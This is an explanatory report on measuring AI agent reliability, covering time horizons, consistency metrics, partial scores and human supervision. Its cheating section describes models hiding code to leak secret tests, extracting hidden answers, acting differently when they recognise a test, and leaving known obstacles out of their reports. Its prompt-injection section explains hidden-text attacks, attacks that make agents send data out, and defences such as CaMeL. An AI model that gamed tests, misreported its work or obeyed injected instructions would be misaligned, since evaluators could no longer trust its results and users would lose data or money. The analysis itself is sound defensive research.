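METR times people on a set of software tasks, then has an agent attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures against the logarithm of the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which its fitted success rate is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80% horizons, which are shorter because agents succeed less often as tasks get longer.

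An agent with a five-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert five hours. This doesn't mean that the agent runs for five hours, or that it can replace a person for five hours of any kind of work. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher, gives a horizon of roughly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the longest measured at the time.

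In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

A company that wants an agent to handle customer refunds unsupervised would care more about a 99% horizon, which METR does not publish. Such a figure would depend on very rare failures. An agent with a true success rate of 99% has a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without failing, while one with a true rate of 97% has a 19% chance of failing at most once. It would be hard to tell these agents apart using a few hundred tasks spread over many different lengths. One task with a faulty answer key could also affect the score as much as all of the better agent's real errors.

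### Testing a constant failure rate

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of METR's results that carries compounding error over from steps to time. In Ord's model, an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute of human work in the task, much as a radioactive atom has a fixed chance of decaying each minute. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

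success = 0.5^(t/h).

A task twice as long as the horizon therefore has a 25% chance of success. To find the 80% horizon, set success to 0.8 and solve for t/h:

t/h = log 0.8 / log 0.5 ≈ 0.32.

The model makes a prediction that is easy to test: every agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum comments, gives METR's figures for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. METR originally measured Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%.

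| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

All three fall short of the prediction, Opus 4.5 by the most. On a 27-minute task, Ord's formula gives Opus 4.5 a 94% chance of success, while METR's curve gives it 80%, which means about three times as many failures. The measured curve is flatter than the predicted one, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on tasks beyond the 50% horizon.

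A mixture of familiar and unfamiliar tasks would produce this pattern. The agent would fail some half-hour tasks because it is bad at that kind of work, and complete some much longer ones because they are routine. If so, length is only part of what makes a task hard, and an agent's failures don't simply accumulate minute by minute. This matters to anyone who needs an agent to succeed more than half the time, because between o3 and Opus 4.5 the 50% horizon tripled but the 80% horizon grew by only about a third.

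The measured 80% horizons are less certain than they look, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

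All three measured 80% horizons lie in this flat stretch, where a small change in success rate corresponds to a large change in task length, so some of the shortfall may come from the shape of the curve METR fits.

The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post whose analysis relies mostly on AI-written code, estimates that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.5, that gives a range of about two to eleven hours. But an error that affected every task equally would shift the 50% and 80% horizons together, so it couldn't explain the gap between 93 minutes and 27.

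Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single model's time horizon. This would not hold if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

### Average success and consistency

A time horizon describes average performance over many tasks. Pan and colleagues argue that such an average measures capability, whereas reliability is the probability that a system works correctly, without unacceptable side effects, each time someone uses it. They say a claim of reliability also needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions and evidence from the exact system in use. If the shop gives its returns agent a new model or tool, it should repeat any tests that the change affects.

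Agents with the same average score can differ greatly in consistency. For example, two agents might each complete 70% of the returns in a test. One always completes the same 70% and fails the rest. The other has a 70% chance of completing any given return, so it may fail on Tuesday at a request it completed on Monday.

τ-bench (the first letter is the Greek tau) appeared in 2024 with a measure that separates such agents. It tests them on simulated customer service, including changing bookings and issuing refunds. Its measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. Over four attempts the steady agent scores 0.70, while the erratic agent scores 0.7⁴, or 0.24.

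Another common measure, pass@k, requires only one success in k attempts, and it reverses the ranking. The steady agent still scores 0.70, but the erratic agent scores 1 − 0.3⁴, or 0.99. A developer who reports pass@4 could therefore rate an agent much higher than a customer who needs all four attempts to succeed, which is what pass^4 measures.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure they call outcome consistency. They run each task several times, take the share of successful runs p̂, and calculate

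outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p̂ − 1)².

A task that the agent always completes or always fails contributes 1, and one that it completes half the time contributes 0. The steady agent scores 1, and the erratic agent scores (2 × 0.7 − 1)², or 0.16.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 70% | 70% |
| At least one success in four attempts (pass@4) | 0.70 | 0.99 |
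| Four successes in four attempts (pass^4) | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |

These two agents are the extremes, since any agent that averages 70% must have a consistency between 0.16 and 1. At an average of 95%, the lowest possible consistency is 0.81. This gives some support to the objection that agents will become reliable without separate work once they are capable enough, but only for averages near 100%. An agent that fails every attempt also has a consistency of 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

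The erratic agent is the better choice when a program can check each result, as with many coding tasks, because it can try again after a failure and will complete nearly every task within four attempts. Trying again doesn't help when a failed attempt sends money to the wrong card, so the shop would do better with the steady agent, once its staff had learned which returns to handle themselves.

### How reliable 15 models were

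Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves browsing the web and working with files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. Other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

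Each agent attempted every task five times, with the model's random sampling turned off where the provider allowed it. The team also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the names and formats that the tools used. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, and a language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but the combined reliability score rose only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. This score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, which changed in quite different ways.

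#### Consistency

Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. The amount of computation they used also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and therefore vary more between runs.

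True consistency is probably even lower than the published scores, because testing an erratic agent only five times makes it look steadier than it is. It will succeed on all five runs of some tasks by luck. The imaginary agent with a 70% chance of success on every task would score about 0.33 on average over five runs, although its true score is 0.16.

#### Robustness

Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats. This fits the earlier point about recovery, since a failing tool often returns an explicit error that the model can respond to. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, by amounts that varied a lot between models. A customer who writes "end my plan" wants the same thing as one who writes "cancel my subscription", but some agents were more likely to succeed with one wording than another. The newest models generally did modestly better.

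The combined score rose so little partly because failing tools and changed formats account for two ninths of it, and most models were already close to the maximum on both.

#### Predictability

An agent's stated confidence can be informative in two ways. The agent is well calibrated if it completes about 80% of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports more confidence on the tasks it completes than on those it fails. The erratic agent could be perfectly calibrated by reporting 70% every time, but identical reports wouldn't help anyone decide which results to check.

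To capture both, Rabanser and colleagues use a version of the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts:

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)².

Here c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The erratic agent would score 0.79 if it always reported 70% confidence. The steady agent would score 1 if it reported 100% confidence on the tasks it completes and 0% on the others.

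Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matches how often they succeed overall, and Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination, or how well an agent's confidence separates its correct results from its wrong ones, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

#### Safety

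Safety here has a narrow meaning, namely how often agents broke rules during legitimate tasks and how serious the violations were:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations).

Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that breaks a rule on 10% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.95 for safety. An agent that breaks a rule on 5% of tasks, always at the highest severity, gets the same score, though a bank might regard it as much worse. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the combined score because averages can hide rare disasters.

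Recent models broke rules much less often, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The evidence covers only a small part of what agents do, since it comes from two tests, each with a single scaffold, and includes only 26 airline tasks. The safety results are the least certain because they depend on a language model's judgement. The finding of low consistency is more trustworthy because it only requires counting successes, and turning off random sampling should, if anything, have made the agents look more consistent.

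Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work. At L5, where the user only observes, one job in ten would go wrong without anyone stepping in.

### Computer use since OSWorld

On OSWorld, a 2024 test of everyday computer tasks, Claude scored 14.9% when its computer use feature launched, compared with about 72% for people. By 2026, the ordinary agent in Su and colleagues' experiment scored 66.3% on a sample of the tasks, about six points below the human figure.

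Researchers have since published a successor, OSWorld 2.0. One published result, 20.6%, is the share of tasks that an agent completed in full. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a score of 72.6%, but this is a partial score, which also gives credit for completing parts of a task. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that agents more than tripled their performance.

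Suppose a test consists of ten kettle returns, each with five equally weighted steps: finding the receipt, opening the order, attaching the photograph, choosing a refund and submitting the form. An agent that does everything except submit the form on all ten returns has a partial score of 80% and a full-completion rate of zero. An agent that finishes eight returns and never starts the other two scores 80% on both measures.

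An agent's full-completion rate can't be higher than its partial score, but neither number otherwise determines the other. GPT-6 Astra's partial score of 72.6% is compatible with any full-completion rate from zero to 72.6%. An agent that completed 20.6% of tasks in full could have a partial score of nearly 100% if it almost finished the rest. The 52-point gap between 20.6% and 72.6% is therefore not evidence of progress. Partial scores help developers find where an agent gets stuck, but a customer waiting for a refund needs the agent to submit the form.

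### Cheating on tests

An agent can pass a test without doing the task, so even full completion can be misleading. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a secret set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

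This resembles the reward hacking that can arise in training, but here it spoils the measurement. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

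An agent's measured success rate depends on how testers count cheating. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at long tasks. It cheats in four, and of the other six, three succeed and three fail. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers exclude the four attempts that involved cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

METR's usual method could understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extended up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

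METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend. That judgement is reasonable, but it uses the trend to interpret a measurement that would normally be evidence about the trend. METR also warns that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

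Models may also behave differently when a task looks like a test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November 2026, showed more signs of this evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. A model that behaves better in tests will look more reliable than it is in use, and repeating the same test would not correct this.

### Work that a program cannot grade

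METR has been adding tasks that need more judgement. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including competing to train a small language model quickly and assessing a set of arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title includes the claim that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

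Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes how METR updated the plot with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgement than on coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

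A likely reason is that developers can train models much more easily on work that a program can check. Such work is also easy to include in a benchmark, so benchmarks tend to contain the kind of work agents do best.

OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work avoid part of this problem because the tasks are real. *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, reported that the company's agents could handle well-defined research tasks with people directing the work, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. This joint work is valuable, but it is very different from an agent completing the task alone.

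A November report under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, estimates how often agents succeeded on their own:

| Estimated human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In these figures, as in METR's results, success falls more slowly with task length than Ord's model predicts. Under its constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 46% in October would become 21% for tasks twice as long, but OpenAI reports 35%. The 23% in March would become 5%, but OpenAI reports 13%.

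Selection could explain some of this, because researchers choose which tasks to give agents and may not delegate long ones that look hopeless. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may also account for part of the improvement since March.

The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

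Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data of this kind to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. OpenAI's agents succeeded less than half the time even on tasks of two to four hours, whereas METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours. Naam also finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

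However, the two sets of hours are not quite the same. A task that takes three hours for a researcher who knows OpenAI's code might take an outsider a full day, so METR could classify it as much longer. OpenAI's success rates also at least doubled in seven months. Naam makes a stronger case against using METR's horizons to forecast performance at work than against the evidence that agents are improving.

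Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. This is one employer applying its own standard, but the test resembles the decision other employers have to make.

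Users also can't rely on an agent to point out where its work falls short. OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. If the shop tells the returns agent that it rejected the photograph, but the agent leaves this out of its closing message, the customer may wait weeks for a refund before she discovers the problem.

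## Hostile instructions in the content an agent reads

Reliability tests mostly measure the mistakes agents make when nobody is trying to cause them, but anyone can publish a web page designed to make agents act against their users' wishes. Anthropic warned of these attacks, known as prompt injection, when it launched computer use in 2024, and developers still have no complete fix.

### One stream of text

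A language model receives its standing instructions, the user's request and every tool result as one sequence of tokens. The scaffold labels the parts, but the labels are tokens too, and nothing forces the model to treat the text under "tool result" only as information. Training makes the model more likely to follow some parts than others but doesn't guarantee it. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models can't reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from.

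Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the site runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's data to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent separation. A blanket rule against following instructions in web pages would also make agents much less useful. For example, the kettle agent was right to get a photograph when it read that damaged goods need one.

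Suppose the customer now asks her agent to read some reviews and buy a new kettle.

1. The agent opens a review page. Its author has added a paragraph in white letters on a white background, telling AI assistants to order a box of descaling tablets with the kettle.
2. The scaffold adds the page's text to the history. The text no longer has any colour, so the hidden paragraph looks like the rest of the review.
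3. The model chooses its next action from a history that contains both the customer's request and the instruction about tablets. It might usually ignore the second, but this time it requests both items.
4. The scaffold runs the tool call, which is perfectly valid, and the shop receives an ordinary order from the customer's account.

The customer loses a few dollars, but the same method can do much more harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model gives the example of an e-mail with hidden instructions for an agent to forward a month of internal messages. An attacker could send it to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an internal OpenAI demonstration in which a planted e-mail made an agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only wanted an out-of-office reply.

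### The three conditions for stealing data

Willison identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one prevents the theft but may also remove something the customer wants.

| Condition removed | Effect on the attacker | What the kettle agent can't do |
|---|---|---|
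| Access to private data | There is nothing worth stealing | Find the receipt or open the order |
| Exposure to untrusted content | The hostile text never reaches the model | Read reviews, search results or incoming mail |
| A way to send data out | The stolen data stays where it is | Submit a claim, write to the shop or browse freely |

The third condition is hard to remove because so many ordinary actions send data. An agent can send out stolen text by including it in the address of a web page it opens or an image it loads. Software companies usually fix a reported attack by blocking the route it used, but users who connect their own tools through MCP can easily recreate all three conditions. Willison describes an attack on GitHub's MCP server, which provided all three by itself because it could read public comments that anyone could write, open private code, and publish changes.

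Willison also cites an attack by the security company PromptArmor on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Text one pixel high on a web page led the agent to collect passwords and code from the user's files and send them out by visiting a malicious site.

Browser agents are especially exposed because they read untrusted pages while logged in to the user's accounts. Since 1995, browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data, but an agent can read both sites and carry text between them. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that University of Washington researchers tested seven agentic browsers early that year and found that in four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from another site. Mascellino's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (2026)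 reports that the security company LayerX got several AI browsers to leak login details.

Removing one of Willison's conditions doesn't prevent harms other than data theft. The descaling tablets cost the customer money without anyone stealing her data, and an agent that can't send data out could still delete her mail.

### Training, filters, permissions and confirmation

Developers can teach a model to ignore embedded instructions by attacking it themselves and training it on the attacks that work. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find attacks on its Atlas browser before criminals do. This training makes the model less likely to follow hostile text, but an attack worded unlike any it was trained on may still succeed.

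Filters check incoming content before the model acts on it. VentureBeat reports that two of Meta's safeguards, a filter and a program that audits the agent's behaviour, together cut the success rate of attacks from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public test with 97 tasks. Some products claim to catch 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep rewording an attack until one version gets through.

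Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do even if the model follows the hostile text. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes fixed rules, enforced outside the model, that restrict which addresses the Gemini agent may open or send information to. Google says it uses them because no detector catches every injection. But permissions can't block an action that the user's task requires. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows e-mail, an injected instruction can still send private data in a plausible message. An agent that may buy a kettle from a shop can probably buy tablets there too, unless the customer has set a tight spending limit.

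Google also has its agent ask the user to confirm high-impact actions. This would stop the purchase of the tablets if the customer read the order before approving it, but people often don't.

### Keeping the reader away from the controls

CaMeL, a design from 2025, assumes that a model may follow hostile text and limits what happens when it does. It uses two models. One plans the job without seeing any untrusted content, and the other reads that content but has no tools. If the customer asks for an e-mail with the name and price of the best-reviewed kettle, the first model might write this program:

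```
page  = open_page(review_site)
name  = reader(page, "best-reviewed kettle")
price = shop_price(name)
send_email(customer, name, price)
```

Ordinary software then runs the program. It labels each value with its source and checks the labels against a set of rules before every tool call. One rule might forbid using text from a web page as the recipient of an e-mail.

When the reader reaches the paragraph about tablets, it can't buy them or add a line to the program. The worst it can do is return the wrong name, so the customer gets an e-mail about the wrong product.

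*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than three simpler defences: restricting the available tools, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after it. CaMeL completed somewhat fewer tasks, a drop the paper calls comparatively modest. Much of CaMeL's protection comes from limits on what the model reading untrusted text can do, so it depends less on the wording of the attack. That makes it less of a concern than usual that AgentDojo is a fixed test.

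CaMeL's main limitation, though, is that the planning model has to write the program before any model has read the page. When the kettle agent found that the return period had expired, it switched to the manufacturer's warranty. A CaMeL program could do this only if the planning model had included that possibility. In effect, CaMeL writes a new fixed workflow for each request and gives up some of the freedom that makes agents useful.

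Someone also has to write the rules, and strict rules will block some legitimate actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the programs use a restricted form of Python, which is hard to check thoroughly before it runs, and proposes a simpler language designed for security. Using several agents creates another route for attacks, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* illustrates how an instruction planted in a database can pass from one agent to another.

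### How often attacks succeed

In Anthropic's September 2026 tests of Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded between zero and 57% of the time, depending mainly on the setting, the attacker and the safeguards. Three of the four tests below used Shade, an automated attacker that learns from earlier attempts, made by the security company Gray Swan.

| Setting | How the attacks were chosen | Attempts | Success without extra safeguards | Success with them |
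|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Shade, trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding | A stronger Shade, trained for longer on the same scenarios | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Computer use | Shade, trained on the test cases | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser | Attacks written against the older Opus 4.7 and reused | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 0% |

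In the first three rows, the extra safeguards are filters that inspect tool results. The browser test also used a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

Even with filters, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 coding scenarios, so a low success rate can depend heavily on the attack being weak. Anthropic considers the test deliberately harsh, since real attackers don't usually know the exact task or get 200 attempts unnoticed. That argument is reasonable for an attack on one company's private system, but less so for popular products, which attackers can buy and practise on.

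All the stronger attacker's successes came on requests answered by Opus 4.8, an older model that receives requests Anthropic's filter for cybersecurity misuse flags as risky. Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests in this test, and no attack succeeded on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging evidence about Fable 5.1, but customers get both models, and the filter makes Fable 5.1's resistance to hostile instructions less effective by sending some requests to Opus 4.8. Against Opus 5, released in July, the stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts without filters and 18.21% with them.

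If the browser test's 110 scenarios were a random sample, finding no failures would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7% of scenarios. The test also reused attacks written for an older model, which probably made it easier. Opus 5 had earlier stopped every attack in 129 browser scenarios, which led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result covered only the browser, in Anthropic's own software with its strongest safeguards on.

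To compare models from different companies, Anthropic cites a benchmark that Gray Swan built with developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. It uses a fixed set of attacks that worked on several models, so the attacks don't adapt to the model under test. In the September version, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. For most others, it was between 24% and 53%. In July, Anthropic reported rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 20.0% over 15 attempts and 3.1% for a single attempt. The other companies' models may or may not have had extra safeguards during these tests.

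Anthropic warns against relying on fixed attacks to test defences, citing *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which reports that stronger attacks that adapt to a defence can get past it. Opus 5's attack success rate for 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added 670 attacks and nine scenarios. Anthropic had also changed which safeguards were running, so the new attacks may not explain all of the increase.

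### What a 1% success rate means

If each hostile page has a 1% chance of success, an agent that reads 1,000 of them will follow about ten. If the pages are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%.

Repeated attacks on the same task are poorly modelled as independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on this 2025 model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Evidently, attacks succeeded quickly on some tasks and not at all on others. The expected number of successes in 1,000 pages is still ten without independence, but all ten could come from one trick that works on one kind of task.

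The harm also depends on how many hostile pages agents encounter, which these tests don't measure. Suppose one page in 10,000 is hostile and a customer's agent reads 100 pages a day. If 1% of hostile pages succeed, she could expect one successful attack in about 27 years. A company with a million such customers could expect 100 a day.

### Managing the risk or designing it out

In December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*. The company expects to keep reducing the risk by finding new attacks early, training against them and adding safeguards around the model. Earlier that month, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had said such attacks may never be fully mitigated, according to Tech Digest.

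The improvement in newer models supports OpenAI's approach. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of computer-use tests without safeguards. In September's computer-use test, Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 14 scenarios. The difference is large, though the two tests may have used different attacks.

Unlike a scam, which may deceive one person and fail on the next, wording that works against a model can be reused widely until the developer responds, because millions of customers may use the same model. A low average success rate is therefore not enough protection for an agent that can empty a bank account. The agent needs limits that still apply when the model follows the attacker's text.

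CaMeL could provide such limits for the out-of-office reply in OpenAI's demonstration. Without reading the inbox, the planning model would write a program to draft the reply, so the planted e-mail couldn't add a resignation letter. But if the user had asked the agent to deal with whatever her e-mails required, it would have had to read them before deciding what to do.

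## How people supervise an agent while it works

An agent that has to read a customer's e-mail before deciding what to do can't have all its actions fixed in advance, so it needs supervision during the job as well. A person can supervise it at seven points, from before it starts until after it finishes. With the kettle agent, they look like this:

| Point | What the customer sees | What it can stop | What it costs |
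|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions set beforehand | Settings, such as a $40 spending limit | Every action that a rule covers | Time to write rules, and jobs that fail for lack of a permission |
| Plan review | "Claim a refund, then order a replacement" | Work towards the wrong goal | A wait before the work starts |
| Approval prompt | "Submit return for order 48213?" | That one action | Her attention, every time |
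| Automated check | Usually nothing | Actions that a second model judges risky | Computing time, and some harmless actions blocked |
| Live interruption | The agent's actions as they happen | Anything the agent hasn't done yet | Watching the whole job |
| The agent's own question | "Refund or exchange?" | A wrong guess | A delay until she answers |
| Log | A list of finished actions | Nothing, though she may be able to undo some | Reading time |

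Much of the evidence on how well these work comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and most of it comes from Anthropic itself.

### Permissions and plans

Users of Claude Code can write rules that allow an action, forbid it or require an approval prompt. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, a rule that forbids an action applies in every mode, including the one that skips approval prompts. Ordinary software enforces the rule, so enforcement doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

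A prohibition in plain English is weaker than one the software enforces. Developers can give Claude Code standing instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md, and *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules in such files with the product's built-in controls. An automated analysis estimated that the controls could enforce 16.6% of the rules, and a manual check of a sample suggested that even this was too high. The controls match commands, file locations and web domains, so they can block a particular command but can't enforce "never commit secrets", which depends on what a file contains.

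An instruction given in conversation can also be lost. If a user says "don't push", meaning the agent shouldn't upload its changes, Claude Code's automated check rereads that message before each action. But when the scaffold condenses a long history, it may drop the message.

Strict permissions can prevent useful work too. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that predict which permissions a task will need and withhold the rest. With a small specialised model, 21% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed. With Claude Haiku, a general language model, the figure was 11%, but agents kept more unneeded risky permissions.

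Reviewing a plan takes less foresight than writing rules. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, but normally doesn't edit the code until the user accepts it. The user can change the plan in a text editor, send it back, or approve it and choose how closely to supervise the work. In the kettle example, a customer who only wanted her money back would notice if the plan included ordering a replacement.

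Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some of that difference would exist even if users reviewed both with equal care, since sending back a draft is a normal part of planning and most individual commands are harmless. Users probably also find it easier to judge whether a plan matches their goal than whether a line of code is safe.

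A plan can't cover what the agent hasn't discovered yet, such as the shop requiring the customer to choose between a refund and an exchange. In Claude Code, the click that approves a plan can also switch the session to automated checks, so the plan may be the last thing the user reviews before the work is done.

### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

An approval prompt shows the user a proposed action and waits for a yes or no. Users can stop a harmful action before it happens if they read and understand the prompt. Until August 2026, Claude Code required approval by default before it ran most commands or changed files, so a user could face dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

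Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post from March 2026, reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August, the figure was 97%. Anthropic sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But a high approval rate doesn't establish fatigue by itself, because if one proposed command in a thousand is harmful, a perfectly careful reviewer still approves 99.9% of them.

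Users' efforts to avoid permission prompts are better evidence that they find them a burden. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips these prompts, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, and Python can do nearly everything a shell command can.

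Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them a coding job in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Only 143 of them (13.6%) blocked the command. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

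The setting was artificial, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. A developer would probably look harder at a command that would delete her company's database. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing the prompts with its own product. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline during a session, because people who never read the prompts closely may be more likely to get through 50 of them. Still, developers would have to be several times more careful than these testers for approval prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

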